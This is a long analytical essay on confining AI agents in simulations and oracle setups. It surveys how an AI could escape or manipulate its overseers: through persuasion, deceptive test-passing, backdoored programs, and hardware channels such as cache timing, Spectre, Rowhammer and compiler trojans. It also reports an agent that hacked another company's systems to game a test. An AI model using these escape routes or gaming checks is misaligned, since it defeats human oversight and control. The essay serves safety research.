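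Armstrong suggests using such an agent to search for drugs. It could receive a library of molecules and a description of a site on a protein, and list the molecules most likely to bind there. The experimenters would examine its solutions and test them in reality. He warns that a solution can be dangerous even if the agent has no interest in our world. An agent asked to cure flu might design a virus that makes people nearly immune and kills them several years later. He recommends keeping the virtual world very different from ours and leaving humanlike minds out of it, so that the agent has no opportunity to learn to manipulate people.

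Armstrong also reports a failed variant, an agent meant to know about the real world but ignore it when making decisions. Its task was to find the best action that a particular machine, A, could compute, and it knew that it was running on A. Anything it calculated was therefore something A could calculate, so it could work on the task directly. If it were modified, this would no longer be true, so it would avoid modifying itself. But it would also have a reason to stop anyone else from modifying it. It would therefore care what happened to the real machine, and Armstrong feared that it might set aside part of itself to manipulate the outside world.

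### Whether training could produce such goals

Hibbard and Armstrong each write down a goal and define the agent as something that maximises it. Developers instead build current agents by adjusting a neural network until it behaves well in training, and they can't directly read off the goals it has acquired.

Training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. One agent might want a high score in the simulated history, another a high number in the real computer's records, and a third its developers' approval. In a sealed simulation, all three would act alike and receive the same training, and their behaviour would differ only if a way out appeared.

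The developers could add a fake weakness to the host and penalise any agent that used it. An agent that recognised the weakness as fake would learn only to avoid fake weaknesses. This method therefore works best on agents that can't tell when they are being tested, and METR's finding about GPT-5 suggests that language models can sometimes tell.

Hibbard's cut-off has a partial counterpart in ordinary training, which is often split into episodes, with rewards that depend only on what happens within each one. This teaches an agent to do well within the episode, but not necessarily to be indifferent to what comes afterward. An agent that also cared about later events would receive the same reward in training as long as it performed equally well.

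Armstrong's shutdown rule looks easier to train. Developers could flip random bits in some runs and reward the agent for pressing the button. In the Game of Life, an agent that could see the whole grid could calculate each new pattern and detect a single wrong cell. In a complicated world, the agent would have to learn the rules from experience and its model would always be incomplete, so it couldn't easily tell interference from a rule it had not yet learned. Training on random errors might also not prepare it for deliberate changes made by a person.

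Under Cannell's plan, agents would begin by seeking power for themselves, and their developers would gradually replace that goal with concern for others by connecting it to the parts of the network that represent other agents' interests. *Blog post review* doubts that a trained network would contain a goal in a form that people could easily replace, and suggests that an AGI might resist if the developers waited too long. In a later exchange, the reviewer could not think of a likely way for an AGI to resist inside a simbox.

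Nobody appears to have tried to train either Hibbard's or Armstrong's goal into a highly capable agent. The closest evidence comes from agents that acted outside a test to raise their score on it. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent became, in the company's words, "hyperfocused" on its score and broke into another company's systems to look for the answers, even though its objective concerned only the test.

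Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI companies have enormous financial incentives to stop agents from taking unauthorised routes and "still can't do it". Another expert in the same article put more emphasis on the people who had asked the systems to hack and given them the means. Because those agents had been told to hack, their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent trained from the start to care only about a virtual world.

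## Why a perfect host would still leave a way out

Suppose the first premise is true without qualification, and the host confines the agent to the designed channel whatever the agent does. Bugs and unintended signals would then no longer matter, and harm could come only through the channel the experimenters built or from people who decide to open the host. Chalmers, whose leakproof simulation is the extreme case of a sealed host, argued in 2010 that closing these two openings would make the simulation pointless.

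### Chalmers's leakproof simulation

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests creating AI in virtual worlds first, because an AI with a physical body would compete with people for space and energy and could injure them. Ideally, the laws of such a world would allow no action that leads out of it, unlike those in the film *The Matrix*, where swallowing a red pill is enough. AIs could even design more intelligent successors inside, while people watched to see whether the AIs were benign and then decided whether to let them out. Chalmers calls this ideal the leakproof singularity, using "singularity" to mean a runaway growth of intelligence.

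In his view, the ideal fails as soon as anyone observes the virtual world, because observing it moves information from it into ours. An AI must have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting. The observers can also let the AI out by connecting it to the internet or building it a body, and many of the benefits people hope for may depend on that. An AI that can talk to them could describe the lives it would save in the coming months if they let it out. One that can't talk but has read human writing could work out what its observers hope to see and behave that way.

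Chalmers concludes that the builders would also have to stop information from getting in, so they should not communicate with the AI or give it any information about people. But the AI could still learn something about its builders from how they designed its world. Even if it found no clues, it might consider the possibility that its world has designers and act on that. He calls the leakproof singularity "an unattainable ideal" and thinks a superintelligence that wants to leave almost certainly will.

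He still recommends virtual worlds for early, less capable AIs, because keeping them there is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. His pessimism about superintelligence depends on the assumption, which he does not defend at length, that some observation would persuade almost any observer to open the host. That is plausible if the observers watch a whole society for years, but much less so if they only ever receive a list of prime factors.

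### Secure or useful

Any agent, however limited, is useful to the experimenters only if its actions can affect what they do. Let O be everything the experimenters observe, and d(O) what they do as a result. Under full noninterference, O is the same whether the agent cures a disease in its world, plots against its makers or does nothing. Then d(O) is also the same, so the experimenters act exactly as they would have if the agent had done nothing. Only someone who ran the simulation for the sake of its inhabitants would benefit from it.

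To learn from the agent, the experimenters have to let O depend on what the agent does, so its behaviour affects theirs. They can choose how much O may vary and who or what reads it, but they can't learn from the agent without being influenced by it.

Chalmers suggests in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the influence might be small if nobody watches. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and gather statistics at the end, and he expects the greatest danger of leakage to come from simulations that somebody observes. Gathering statistics is still a narrow form of observation. If a million agents each cast one vote and the experimenters see only the percentage in favour, one agent can change it by at most 0.0001 of a percentage point. This protection disappears if the agents are copies that reason alike, since they would all change their votes together.

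### Narrowing the channel

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of Babcock's co-authors, responded to Chalmers in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) with a protocol for questioning a confined superintelligence. He would allow only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI if given enough time, and whose possible answers are equally likely to be correct. Experts would review each question beforehand, and only unintelligent programs with no power to release the AI would interact with it directly.

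His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who picks at random has an even chance of losing three years, an expected delay of a year and a half. An honest AI can remove that delay with a single bit. A hostile AI can at most make sure the scientist starts with the wrong cure. The delay is then a certain three years, and people still get the right cure after six.

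Few important questions are this simple. The scientist must already know that one of the two cures works, and neither cure may hide a danger that the tests would miss. People who had seen the AI answer well would also be tempted to ask it for more than one bit. Yampolskiy does not claim that the protocol would last. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considers long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time.

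Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom consider a wider channel in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, and they find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives three reasons why oracles are not particularly safe: people can fall into traps, give in to social engineering (manipulation that gets them to break security rules) or come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than AIs that act freely, since extra precautions can be added. Dependence can develop without any plan on the oracle's part, because people will probably check its answers less carefully after a thousand good ones.

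Later designs try to remove the oracle's motive for manipulation. *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes two of them. A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read what it writes. One way to build it is to have a random device hide the answer from everybody in, say, 1 per cent of runs. In those runs, a machine later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all the others, people read the answer and the reward is zero, so that

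expected reward = 0.01 × (expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer)

The readers' reactions do not appear on the right-hand side, so an oracle that maximizes only this reward gains nothing by influencing them. But the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. This doesn't affect earthquake forecasts, but a forecast of share prices may stop being true once traders see it.

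A low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for predictions that people do read, and must choose each one from a short list. It might prefer a prediction that comes true because people believe it, such as a forecast of a bank failure that sets off a rush to withdraw money. The list limits how many such predictions it can choose from. Both designs also reward the oracle only for its performance within a single episode, which ends before anyone asks it another question. As with Hibbard's and Armstrong's other goals, nobody knows how to make sure training produces these goals. The designs also rule out open-ended questions and long discussions to clarify a term.

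### What a few bits can do

A message of *k* bits selects one of 2^*k* possibilities. The number rises very quickly:

| Message | Bits | Possible messages | What it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | A choice between two plans |
| A 256-bit answer | 256 | About 1.2 × 10^77 | An encryption key, or the sequence of any protein of up to 59 amino acids |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | A number with 7,225 digits | An argument, a laboratory procedure or a short program |

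The protein figure assumes the 20 standard amino acids, which take about 4.3 bits each. Human insulin has 51 amino acids, so 256 bits are enough to specify a drug. Most of the possible pages in the last row are gibberish, and a page that has to read as English might carry only about 3,000 bits. That still allows far more pages than anyone could examine one by one.

Counting also shows what a narrow channel protects against. Let *h*(*a*) be the probability of a disaster if people receive answer *a* and believe it came from the AI. If a random device chose the answer, the risk would be the average

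R = (sum of *h*(*a*) over all answers) / 2^*k*

The most hostile agent picks the answer with the largest *h*(*a*). That value can't exceed the sum of *h*(*a*) over all the answers, which is 2^*k* × R, so the risk is at most 2^*k* × R. With one bit, a superintelligence can at most double the risk people would run by tossing a coin. If one of two drugs would cause a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a probability of 3 in 1,000, the coin carries a risk of 2 in 1,000, and the worst agent raises it to 3 in 1,000.

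This limit doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, but it weakens quickly as the agent sends more bits. Ten one-bit answers allow a factor of 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million. At 256 bits, the formula gives no useful protection. Choosing when to answer also adds bits. An agent that may answer yes or no at any second within an hour has 7,200 possible messages, or nearly 13 bits.

More importantly, the limit is relative to R, which depends on the question. Nobody would toss a coin to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack, because R would be enormous. An AI that answered that question could do enormous harm with one bit. A narrow channel prevents an agent from explaining a new weapon or making a long argument, but it can't reduce the harm of an action that people have already agreed to take if the answer is yes.

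### Persuading the reader

An agent can do harm through the designed channel in three ways. It can persuade people to do something they otherwise would not, give them an answer that causes harm when they act on it, or pass a test and so lead them to trust it when they shouldn't. Babcock and colleagues wrote that a container should guard against social engineering as well as leaks and cyberattacks. When Chalmers discussed persuasion in 2010, he could cite only Yudkowsky's informal role-playing games. Researchers have since measured how persuasive actual AI systems are.

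*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people as persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI whose job was to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

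| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Forty-three of the debaters later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

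In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for that charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

The most useful result for a simulation host comes from a test in which researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With replies of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the AI did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Multiplying reply length by the number of turns gives about 350 words per conversation, down from 1,900. The restriction therefore removed more than 80 per cent of the text but only about 30 per cent of the persuasive effect, which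 fell from roughly 14 points to 10. At least over this range, narrowing a channel reduces persuasion much less than it reduces the number of words.

The restricted AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up, so a reader's impression of honesty is a weak safeguard for the designed channel.

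The participants were paid volunteers who, unlike a gatekeeper, had no duty to resist, and shifting opinion on a policy question by 14 points is much less than getting trained staff to break a rule. The AIs were told to persuade, so the results are not evidence that an AI would try to get out. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects faded. When they contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. Fading would not help much against an agent that needs only one decision, since a gatekeeper could act right after the conversation, as the donors in the fourth experiment did. Staff who worked with an agent for months would also hear its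 arguments many times, and the experiments did not test repeated persuasion.

### Answers that do harm when people use them

An answer can be dangerous even if the reader remains entirely sceptical. Armstrong's example is a flu cure that kills people several years later. The agent need not intend the harm. For example, a search for molecules that pass a two-year trial would not rule out those that cause damage in the fifth year.

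Software gives a hostile agent more precise control, because the agent could write a program that behaves correctly except when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A careful reader of the program might find the hidden condition, but ordinary testing almost certainly would not. Once the program runs on an outside computer, the original host has no control over it.

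### Test results that do not carry over

In the simplest use of a simulation, the experimenters watch the agent and decide whether it is safe to release. Only that verdict leaves the simulation. It is a single bit, but it can have larger consequences than a page of text, because a pass gives the agent the access that the host blocked.

A passing test result can mislead even when the agent is not deceiving anyone. An agent design that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At a million uses a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily. This calculation holds only if the uses resemble the tests. For temptations that the simulated world does not contain, 3,000 clean runs put no statistical limit on the failure rate.

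An agent that wants to get out and suspects that someone is watching creates a worse problem. Suppose the experimenters start with odds of 9 to 1 that their agent is benign, and then test its behavior. If a deceptive agent would fail the test half the time and a benign one always passes, a pass raises the odds to 18 to 1. If a deceptive agent always passes too, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many times the experimenters repeat the test. Chalmers's superintelligence, which behaves in whatever way makes its observers open the host, is an agent of this kind. A perfect host doesn't improve the test, because it restricts what the agent can do but gives no evidence of why the agent behaves well.

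### What the proposed restrictions achieve

The most effective restriction is to release only answers that a simple program has checked, as Christiano's arbiter does. This works best when exactly one answer is correct. For example, a large number has only one set of prime factors, so if the checker requires them in order of size, the agent can either give that list or fail. The agent therefore controls only one bit of information, even if the list is thousands of bits long. It can't use the answer to persuade anyone, and the answer can do harm only if the question was dangerous, such as a request to factor a bank's encryption key.

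Other checkable problems leave more freedom. A theorem can have a huge number of valid proofs, and an agent could choose one that contains a message to its readers. The experimenters can keep the message from reaching anyone by having the machine check the proof, delete it and report only that it was valid. They can't delete a program they want to run. A checker can confirm that the program meets its specification, which blocks any harm the specification rules out, but the agent still chooses among all the programs that pass.

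Most questions about the world have no such checker. *The NP genie*, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince every competent person who examined it, even if they didn't trust the genie. This protects well against false claims but less well against selective ones, because the genie decides which true evidence people see, and they may never learn what it left out.

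A fixed list of answers almost completely prevents persuasion, since it leaves the AI no room to make an argument. It also means that using an answer can do no more harm than the worst item on the list would. The people who write the list therefore have to understand every option, which rules out questions where they want the AI to think of something new.

Erasing the agent after each run mainly prevents long campaigns. An erased agent can't build up trust over many conversations and then exploit it, and nobody can reward it afterwards, which is also how Hibbard hoped to prevent bribery. But erasure doesn't stop a harmful molecule or program that has already left the host. It also doesn't fully separate the runs. Agents started from the same copy may all pursue the same plan without remembering it, and people who include earlier answers in later questions would be carrying messages between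 them. Chalmers also raises a moral objection. He thinks that if the simulated AIs are conscious, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide, and he suggests slowing it down instead.

None of these measures makes a test result carry over to the real world. "Safe to release" is an item on a short list, an erased agent can have passed its test for the wrong reasons, and no known program can check whether a mind is benign. The experimenters could avoid relying on the verdict by never releasing any agent, even one they have reason to think is benign, and this is Yampolskiy's position. Chalmers is not sure he agrees. He thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI smarter than humans eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

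## Whether a proof about the host holds for the real machine

Chalmers's argument assumes a perfect host. Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Bostrom doubt that anyone could build one, even with a proof, because a proof describes a mathematical model of a computer, while the agent runs on the computer itself. They can still agree with Tegmark and Omohundro that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible.

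### The sceptics' argument

A proof keeps the agent confined only if both halves of this statement are true:

B(machine) ⊆ B(model) ⊆ B(safe)

A safety proof about the host shows that everything a model of the computer can do leaves the agent confined. For the proof to hold for the real machine, the model must also include everything the physical computer can do. That is a claim about physical hardware, which people can support with measurements but can't prove. If the machine can do even one thing that the model leaves out, the proof does not cover that behavior.

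Ordinary use may never reveal such a difference. Suppose one sequence of operations in 10^15 makes a processor behave differently from what its manual describes. A computer that tried a billion random sequences a day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to hit one, but an agent that could work out the right sequence would need only one attempt.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use effects that its designers don't know about. He compares this to sending the plans for an air conditioner to the eleventh century. People there might manage to build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky responds to a plan for securing the whole internet by asking whether the new software would be "formally unhackable even taking into account hardware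 vulnerabilities like Rowhammer", a flaw in memory chips.

His parable *That Alien Message*, as adapted by Arthur Frost, puts humans in the agent's position. They discover that less intelligent, five-dimensional aliens are simulating them, study the aliens' messages and technology for millions of subjective years, and escape through flaws in the aliens' systems. The story depends on the aliens sending messages for the humans to study, and a sealed host would give an agent much less to study.

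In a 2015 talk, Bostrom warned against being confident that we could keep "a superintelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever". Yampolskiy, in his work on what he calls verifier theory, argues that every verifier, whether a person or a program, would need another verifier to check it, and so on without end. He concludes that more checking can raise our confidence in a proof but can never make it certain.

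Yampolskiy's regress applies equally to bridges and aircraft, so it can't show that any particular host is unsafe. Yudkowsky's argument is harder to answer, because engineers can't list effects that nobody has discovered. Omohundro concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, writing that weak models are often good enough against a typical human adversary, but that powerful AI adversaries will look for and try to exploit weaknesses in the design model.

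The agent still has to discover, from inside the simulation, how the real machine differs from the proof's model of it. The researchers who discovered the hardware flaws described below could run any program they liked, time it precisely and examine the machine afterwards. An agent with a command line could also run programs of its choice and usually time them precisely. An agent that only moves a simulated body can do none of these things unless the simulator has a bug.

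### Errors in the specification and around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for differences of this kind in software. They examined three research systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. Over more than eight months, the team read the code and tested it with deliberately unreliable networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

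| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and network | 11 | A server could mistake part of one request for further commands |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out the same request twice would still have passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, the tool reported that the proof had succeeded |
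| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The specification error in the table was easy to miss because IronFleet did discard repeated requests, even though its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that the omission was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved, and a proof can't settle that kind of disagreement.

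The tool error was more alarming because the tool would have approved any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The prover's reasoning was sound, but the code that read its messages was faulty.

The study also gives good evidence that proofs work. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to write, and found none. They counted 12 such errors in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They say a proved component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users.

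A simulation host also has a shim layer, which includes the code that receives the agent's moves, the code that passes results to the checker, and the start-up code. In the three systems, this interface was only a few hundred lines, short enough to review and test thoroughly. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and no bugs in its shim layer. With only three systems, this could be chance, but it supports keeping the shim small.

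Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports a similar pattern in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification that covers the core of the protocol but leaves out details such as replacing a failed computer or handling corrupted network packets. Engineers who turn the specification into a product have to fill in these details from their own assumptions, and a simple test exposed some of their mistakes.

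The specification for confinement is short, so reviewers can concentrate on whether its list of what an outside observer can see omits anything, such as time.

### The compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed why reading a program's source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. A compiler is itself a program, and an old version of it usually compiles the new one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a secret password to the login program when the compiler compiled it, and the other added both alterations to any compiler it compiled. He could then remove both alterations from the compiler's source code, and each new version would still inherit them from the old one.

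A proof about a host's source code also misses anything the compiler adds, and there are three good replies to this problem. The first is to prove that the machine code matches the source, as seL4's developers have done for some processors. The compiler then doesn't have to be trusted, because anything it added would make the proof fail.

A second reply, from the computer scientist David Wheeler, is to check the suspect compiler with another one. The engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code. If the suspect compiler has not been altered and always produces the same output from the same input, the final program should be bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference unless both compilers contained it.

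The third is to use a compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert. Fonseca and colleagues report that tests found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages but found 11 elsewhere in the compiler.

The program that checks the proofs also runs on a computer and is usually compiled. But proof checkers can be small, and several teams can write their own and run them on different kinds of machine. To make them all accept a false proof, an altered compiler would have to recognise programs that had not yet been written when it was altered.

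The agent can't plant such an alteration from inside the simulation. It would have to come from a person or from another AI that helped build the host. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write both the code and the proofs, so under their plan the proof checker is the one program people should write without AI.

### Caches

The remaining layers are physical. A processor can use data much faster than main memory can supply it, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Reading from a cache takes a few billionths of a second, while reading from main memory takes closer to a hundred billionths.

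Programs that share a cache compete for space in it. If one program fills the cache, it pushes out the second program's data, which makes the second program's next reads slower. The second program can time those reads to learn what the first one did, although neither has touched the other's memory. The cache is therefore a covert channel like the ones Lampson described, and a reference monitor detects no violation.

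Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017) measured the speed of such a channel in *Hello from the Other Side*. They sent data between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud at more than 45 kilobytes per second without errors, about a thousand times the rate of earlier channels there. When other programs kept the machine extremely busy, the rate dropped to 34 kilobytes per second at worst, still without errors. They note that caches are invisible to the operating system and other software, so software that controls only access to memory cannot block the channel. In a talk with the same title, Schwarz and Weber (2017) blamed the hardware's design rather than a software bug and said there was no known countermeasure.

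A channel doesn't have to be that fast to matter:

| Rate | Data sent in a day | Time to send a model with eight billion parameters (16 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 86,400 bits, enough for 337 encryption keys or three and a half pages of text | About 4,000 years |
| 45 kilobytes per second | 3.9 gigabytes | About four days |

An upper limit on leakage can stop an agent from copying itself out, but the limit would have to be extremely low to stop it from leaking a password or a set of instructions. At one bit per second, the bound of 2^*k* × R on the harm of a short answer becomes useless in well under a minute.

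All these channels need a receiver. Maurice and colleagues controlled both virtual machines and ran a cooperating program in each. If a simulation has a computer to itself, no other virtual machine can receive a signal through the cache, so the only possible receivers are the host's own programs.

### Speculative execution

Processors also save time through speculative execution. When the next instruction depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the likely outcome and carries on, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Until 2018, most people who reasoned about software assumed that the discarded work had no effect they needed to consider.

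Suppose a program reads item *i* from a list of 100 only after checking that *i* is less than 100. We can prove that the program never reads past the end of the list. But the processor may predict that the check will succeed and read past the end before the check finishes. It then discards what it read, but traces remain in the cache, where another program may be able to detect them by timing its own reads.

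Researchers announced two families of attacks that exploit this behaviour in January 2018. Spectre causes the processor to guess wrongly while running another program, in a way that reveals that program's data. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory, because some processors fetched data before they finished checking whether the program was allowed to have it. Proofs about software remained mathematically correct, but they relied on the false assumption that a processor leaves no trace of a result it discards.

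Later that year, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* that researchers had found several variants, and then seven more attacks through a systematic search. Researchers were still finding such attacks in September 2025, when a group at ETH Zurich described VMScape, which let a program inside a virtual machine read secrets from the host software running that machine. It affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. The defence, which clears the processor's stored predictions, slowed common workloads by about 1 per cent.

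These attacks let a program read data but not change it. An agent could use them to learn passwords or the layout of the host's memory, but it would need another flaw to act on what it learned.

### Removing the differences in time

seL4's developers are working on a general defence called time protection. Operating systems already stop one program from changing another's memory, and time protection would stop one program from changing how long another takes. When two compartments take turns on a processor, the kernel does three things:

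1. It gives each compartment its own part of any cache that it can divide.
2. It resets everything it can't divide, such as the smallest caches and the stored predictions, before the next compartment starts.
3. It starts the next compartment at a fixed time, however long the reset took.

The third step is necessary because the reset time can carry a signal. Suppose the reset takes 10 microseconds when the cache holds no changed data and 50 when it is full of changed data. An agent could choose which by controlling what it leaves in the cache, and the next compartment could read one bit from its own start time. With 100 switches a second, the agent could send 100 bits a second. If the kernel always waits the full 50 microseconds, this signal disappears, and the switches use at most half a per cent of the processor's time. But 50 microseconds must be the longest the reset can take, because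 an agent that could make it take 51 could send a signal again.

A proof of time protection needs to show that the kernel either divides or resets every component that can affect timing, so that a compartment's speed depends only on its own past. It doesn't need to predict exactly how long each instruction takes, which would be hopeless on a modern processor. The kernel can divide or reset a component only if the processor provides a way to do so. When seL4's developers tested x86 and Arm processors, they found components that software could not reset, and they have asked manufacturers to guarantee a way to reset such components. The proof was still unfinished when Sison reported on it, and even a finished proof would depend on the manufacturer having disclosed every component that can affect timing.

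Time protection also works best when compartments take turns. Programs running at the same moment on different cores still share the connection to main memory, and heavy use by one slows the others. Guillotine avoids this by giving the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory. Mickens and colleagues add that a model could use hidden state in its own cores to leave messages for itself, so their hypervisor can erase that state. The model and the hypervisor still share the small area of memory that holds requests, and the hypervisor can see when each request arrives.

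A third option is to make the simulator do the same work whatever the agent does, as the Game of Life program does, so that the agent can't affect the cache or the processor's guesses. Cryptographers have written programs this way for years to protect their keys. In 2024, however, the paper GoFetch showed that some Apple processors inspect the data they load and, if a value looks like a memory address, fetch whatever is stored there. On such a processor, a group of Game of Life cells that looked like an address could change the contents of the cache, even though the program never used those cells as an address.

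### Memory

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between refreshes, some neighbouring cells lose so much charge that their bits flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel caused it in 110 of 129 memory modules.

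Rowhammer is worse for a confinement proof than a timing channel because it changes data. Berger and Naseredini point out in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* that programming languages assume that using one memory location does not modify others. Part (a) of the Game of Life proof relies on this assumption to show that memory outside the working area stays unchanged, and seL4's integrity proof relies on it too. Under Rowhammer, a program that uses its own memory in an unusual way can alter memory it has no right to write to.

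Manufacturers have added defences to each generation of memory, and researchers have repeatedly found ways past them. In September 2025, a group from ETH Zurich and Google reported an attack called Phoenix that flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, which had built-in protection and came from one manufacturer. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed programs by about 8 per cent. Under a newer DDR5 standard, the memory counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before the count gets too high.

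*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two Rowhammer attacks on graphics memory, GDDRHammer and GeForge. One of them caused 1,171 bit flips on an Nvidia RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. GeForge got from graphics memory into the computer's main memory and took full control of the host. seL4's proofs assume that devices do not misbehave in this way, but here a program that was only supposed to use the graphics processor caused the misbehaviour.

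These results may not apply to every agent. Rowhammer attacks generally require the attacker's own code to run uninterrupted for some time, and the attacker has to know a good deal about the memory and its contents. Flipping the wrong bit usually just crashes the computer. An agent that controls only a simulated body has to get the simulator to produce the harmful pattern of reads, probably without seeing the result. If the simulator runs on a fixed schedule, its designers can calculate in advance how often it opens each row of memory and keep that number well below the level at which bits flip.

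Running the simulation on several computers at once would help too. Suppose that one cell in 10,000 is weak enough to flip, and that each computer has eight billion cells. A single computer then has 800,000 weak cells. Three computers run the same simulation and compare their results, and everything stops if they disagree. To go unnoticed, a flip would have to happen in the same place on all three. If weak cells are randomly distributed, the expected number of places where this is possible is

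8,000,000,000 × (1/10,000)³ = 0.008

Most sets of three computers would have no such place. Modules from the same production line might have weak cells in similar positions, so the designers should buy from different manufacturers. The part that compares the results joins the trusted computing base, but it can be very simple.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that hardware errors are no use to an agent. Once the designers have removed every source of unpredictability from the simulation, only random errors such as those from cosmic rays are left, and nobody can learn from pure randomness. This is a good argument about cosmic rays, but Rowhammer flips depend on what the program does and often recur in the same cells. An agent that could both cause them and see their effects could learn from them.

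Berger and Naseredini put Rowhammer into the mathematical model, so that proofs about programs can account for it. A more ambitious model would describe the physics of the memory chip and identify every dangerous pattern of reads, so that a compiler could avoid them. The proof would then depend on that model, and manufacturers would have to show that each chip they sold matched it, even after the chip had aged or overheated.

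### Signals that nobody designed

Sceptics often cite an experiment in which an automated search used a physical effect the experimenters had not thought of. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A computer connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, measured the output, and kept and varied the arrangements that scored best. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

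Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds that each measurement lasted, and the scoring formula rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise.

Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. When the researchers simulated the circuits with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

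Bostrom retells the radio story in *Superintelligence* (2014) to show that a search process can find solutions its designers didn't expect. The search had no understanding of radio, so an intelligent agent would presumably do better. The experiment is also a clear case of B(machine) being larger than B(model), because the simulation contained every effect the researchers knew to include and still gave the wrong answer.

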